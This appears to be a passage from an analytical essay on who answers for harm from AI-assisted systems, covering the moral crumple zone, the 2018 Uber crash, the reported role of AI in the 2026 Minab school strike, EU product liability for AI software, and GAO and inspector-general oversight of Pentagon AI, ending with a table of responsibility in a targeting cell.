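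In another reply, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon did. This guarantees there is someone to question, but agreeing to take the blame doesn't give that person control over the weapon. An officer who accepts blame for events they cannot influence is a scapegoat, even if they volunteered.

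Assigning responsibility works better when each person has the power to carry out their duties. A data manager can answer for the age of database entries, and a testing official for the stated error rates. An investigator can then ask whether each person did their job, without first explaining why the model produced a particular label. Some harm will still occur even when everyone does their job. In those cases, it is probably fairest for the state or company that chose to use the system to pay compensation, whether or not anyone was at fault.

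### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite danger is that people will find someone to blame too easily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the moral crumple zone in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where an indicator light led operators to believe that a relief valve had closed when it was stuck open, much like the false valve reading at Milford Haven.

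After an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but decided not to charge the company. Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that the car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and they criticised Uber's safety management.

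Vasquez was at fault, so the case only partly illustrates Elish's point. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, which invites automation bias, and only that person has been convicted. In the targeting cell, the approving officer is the most exposed because the officer's name is on the approval. An investigator should first establish how long the officer had, what the screen displayed and whether a refusal would have been tolerated. Elish's argument doesn't excuse an officer who had twenty minutes and opened nothing.

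### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that investigates civilian harm, identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Early Iranian tolls were higher, but a local prosecutor later put the toll at 156. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and parents said they had half an hour or less to fetch their children.

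The deaths and destruction are established, and there is strong evidence that American missiles caused them, although Washington has not formally accepted responsibility. In March, an unnamed US official said that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation would follow (Michigan Public, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose" (Lotz, 2026). A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck.

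A UN fact-finding mission, which reported in September, is the only official investigation to have published a finding. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States carried out the strike and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also concluded that US forces failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The mission made the same war-crime finding about a strike on a sports centre, which Central Command denies carrying out. Gritten (2026), in *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, reports that the two strikes killed at least 177 people.

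The mission made this finding on "reasonable grounds", a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a conviction, and US officials did not answer its requests for information or a meeting. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes the school building as an intentional target and reports that the mission also rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the neighbouring military base had gone astray. But the attackers could have aimed at the building without knowing that it was a school. The mission describes a failure to verify the target, which is compatible with their having thought the building was military.

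The Pentagon's findings are known only through leaks, which consistently point to an outdated record. The site had changed, but the military's intelligence entry had not been updated, as Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that staff, for "expediency", ignored repeated alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence. The sources are unnamed, and no public document has confirmed their allegation.

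### Did AI play a part?

The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that investigators examined early on whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. It also reported that Claude worked with the Maven Smart System to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets.

In September Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials involved in an unreleased internal review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays those findings, but its headline overstates them, since AI was one factor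 among several and the Pentagon has published nothing. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. He may well be right, but his belief is not evidence, and AI could have contributed even if a person made the final decision.

People with access to the inquiry reportedly think AI contributed, but nobody has shown publicly that the strike would not have happened without it. "Maven recommended the site" could mean that a model picked out the building, or that the software passed on an entry analysts had written years before. The CNN and Bloomberg accounts also suggest different failures. Staff may have trusted the software too much by relying on its recommendation, or too little by dismissing its warnings about old data. They could also have done both in the same hour, accepting the target and clicking past the alert.

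A handful of records would settle most of this:

- The site's database entry as it stood on 28 February, with the date on which someone last verified it, would confirm or refute the account of outdated data.
- The target's history would identify who or what first nominated it. If analysts had listed it before Maven existed, the software may only have ranked it.
- The alert log would name anyone who dismissed a warning and the authority they had to do so.
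- The review log would show how long each person had and whether they opened a recent image.
- The saved models and inputs would let investigators run the recommendation again with a corrected entry. If the software still recommended the building, it had a fault of its own.

The formal investigation was to interview planners, commanders and the people who carried out the strike. It should also question whoever maintained the database and configured the alerts, or it will tend to blame the people closest to the launch.

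The investigation began in March and was still unpublished on 23 October, nearly eight months after the strike. The military had also delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October 2015, a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military published a redacted investigation less than seven months later and disciplined 16 people, none of them in a criminal court. The military has good reasons to withhold some details during a war, but the Kunduz case suggests that it can still publish a redacted version.

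Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software could help by comparing new images with old records. But if CNN's sources are right, warnings already existed, so another will help only if it blocks the strike until someone with authority clears it.

### Who answers when a boiler injures someone

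Industrial law eases some of these problems by putting more of the burden on the company. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer on trial must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. If the boiler model proposes too little air and carbon monoxide poisons a technician, the owner has to justify its limits, alarms, training and separate safety system, without the prosecutor having to explain the model's reasoning.

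US safety rules for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals mainly require companies to follow set procedures. A company must review changes to its technology before making them, and must start investigating within 48 hours if an incident caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. Introducing a predictive model that changes settings at a refinery would probably count as a change in technology. If the company skipped the review, an inspector could prove the violation without understanding how the model works.

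The technician might also have a claim against the supplier. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, passed in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts assessing this must consider any ability the product has to keep learning.

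Several of the directive's rules deal with the difficulty of proof. If the technician presents a plausible claim, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the supplier refuses. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the technician shows that they are likely. The supplier can then try to rebut the presumption, so a good log could help either side.

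The directive also makes human approval a weak defence for a supplier, because its liability to the injured person is not reduced when someone else's act contributed to the harm. If the boiler operator carelessly accepted a defective proposal, the supplier still owes the technician full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of that from the plant owner.

Suppliers keep some defences, including the argument that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes it. This defence may be weak when a learned model fails in unfamiliar conditions, because such failures are well known. A supplier also remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the plant owner substantially modifies the product outside the supplier's control, for example by retraining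 the model for a new purpose, the owner can take on the manufacturer's liability.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. The technician can therefore claim for the injury, but the owner has to rely on the supply contract to recover the cost of the boiler and the lost electricity. National law still governs claims that the owner was negligent. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make negligence involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

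### Who checks the organisation

Courts look at harm after it has happened, and few military cases reach them. Whether an organisation keeps its own promises in the meantime depends on outside checks. The most detailed recent check on US defence is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 after a two-year audit.

The Pentagon calls its work to make AI systems safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". Its 2022 plan set out 64 lines of effort, which the digital and AI office leads and the armed services and agencies carry out. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 were unfinished. The division of the AI office that runs the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The department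 had counted 378 uses of AI by then, or 126 for each person in the division, and thought the true number was probably higher.

A working council is supposed to help the services share solutions, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said staff were busy with other work, such as a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had faced problems during that time that collaboration could have helped with. The council has resumed, but it has no charter defining its duties or how often it meets, so GAO considers it "at risk of lapsing again", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

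GAO also surveyed ten defence organisations about one AI use each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, which makes it unlikely that they were doing so themselves. Four said their offices had not identified the system's operational risks. The Marine Corps reported that the responsible-AI tools were unavailable on classified networks, where much targeting work happens. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. The survey dates from the summer of 2025, and ten cases cannot represent the whole department.

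GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and address the division's staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations, but they remain open with no completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing.

These findings don't link the vacancies to any particular strike. The division writes guidance and builds tools, while the services run their own systems. It is also somewhat unclear what a full staff would now do. The January 2026 AI strategy includes its demand for models without restrictive usage policies under Responsible AI, but meeting that demand would not help anyone detect errors such as a mislabelled truck.

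GAO's follow-up also has limits, because an auditor can confirm that a document exists much more easily than that anyone's work has changed. GAO closed an earlier recommendation on AI strategy as implemented because the Pentagon issued a new strategy in November 2023. A year later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* found that the AI office was overdue in producing the plan to carry out that strategy. The AI office neither agreed nor disagreed with the inspector general's recommendations, but it supplied a completed plan, which closed one of them.

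The inspector general has better access than GAO to military operations because the office is part of the department and can examine classified files. The office is also more vulnerable, because the defence secretary can stop an inquiry on certain national security grounds, though Congress must be told, and the president can dismiss the inspector general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, the inspector general who had released the AI evaluation, along with more than a dozen others.

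| Overseer | What it can examine | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Classified files, staff, contractors' documents under subpoena | Recommend changes, refer crimes to prosecutors | The secretary can block some inquiries |
| GAO | Most department records, with less access to intelligence | Publish findings and track the response | It cannot order a change |
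| Congress | Testimony, documents and classified briefings | Issue subpoenas, withhold money, change the law | It acts slowly and needs a majority |
| UN mission on Iran | Witnesses, videos and public records | Publish findings | The US did not respond to it |
| Britain's safety regulator, HSE | Plants, records, equipment and staff | Halt dangerous work, prosecute the company | It may lack AI specialists |

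HSE is the only body in the table that can halt a dangerous activity immediately. Its inspectors can enter a plant, demand records and prohibit work that risks serious injury, and the company can appeal afterwards. No outside body can suspend a targeting cell this way, so the power to stop it stays with the chain of command that wants the targets. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because an inspector who stopped a cell during an attack could get people killed. Congress could add some outside control by making a system's funding depend on published error rates or completed investigations.

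### Assigning responsibility in the targeting cell

The last safeguard against a responsibility gap or a moral crumple zone is to record, before the cell starts work, who answers for each step. In the crane truck case, the analyst and the officer would have to explain their checks, the data manager the 14-month-old entry, and the commander how much time they all had. If nobody can stop a step, or the person who answers for it has no power over it, the system's owner should change the system before using it.

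| Step | Who decides | Who can stop it | Who answers, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector enters service | The official who accepts the risk | That official, or the shift commander | The official, for the approved limits; the supplier, for honest test results |
| The site entry stays on file | The data manager | Any analyst who marks it as out of date | The data manager, for its age and accuracy |
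| The detector labels the vehicle | Nobody; the software applies an approved threshold | The analyst, by rejecting the label | The official who approved the threshold |
| The analyst confirms "launcher" | The analyst | A second analyst or the shift commander | The analyst, for the check; the commander, for the time allowed |
| The staff choose a weapon | The targeting officer, from the ranked options | The approving officer | The targeting officer, for the choice and the expected harm to civilians |
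| The strike gets approval | The approving officer | The approving officer or a superior, on legal advice | The approving officer, for the judgement; the commander, for the rules and workload |
| The order reaches the artillery | Nobody; the software sends what the officer approved | The approving officer, until the unit fires | The system's programme director, for a faithful transmission |
| The artillery fires | The unit's commander | The unit's commander | That commander, for following the order and refusing a plainly unlawful one |
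| Staff assess the result | An analyst outside the cell | A superior can order another assessment, but not suppress the first | That analyst, for an honest account, including "unknown" |
| An inquiry follows | An investigator outside the chain of command | Nobody involved in the strike | The department, for publishing and repairing; the state, for any breach of international law |
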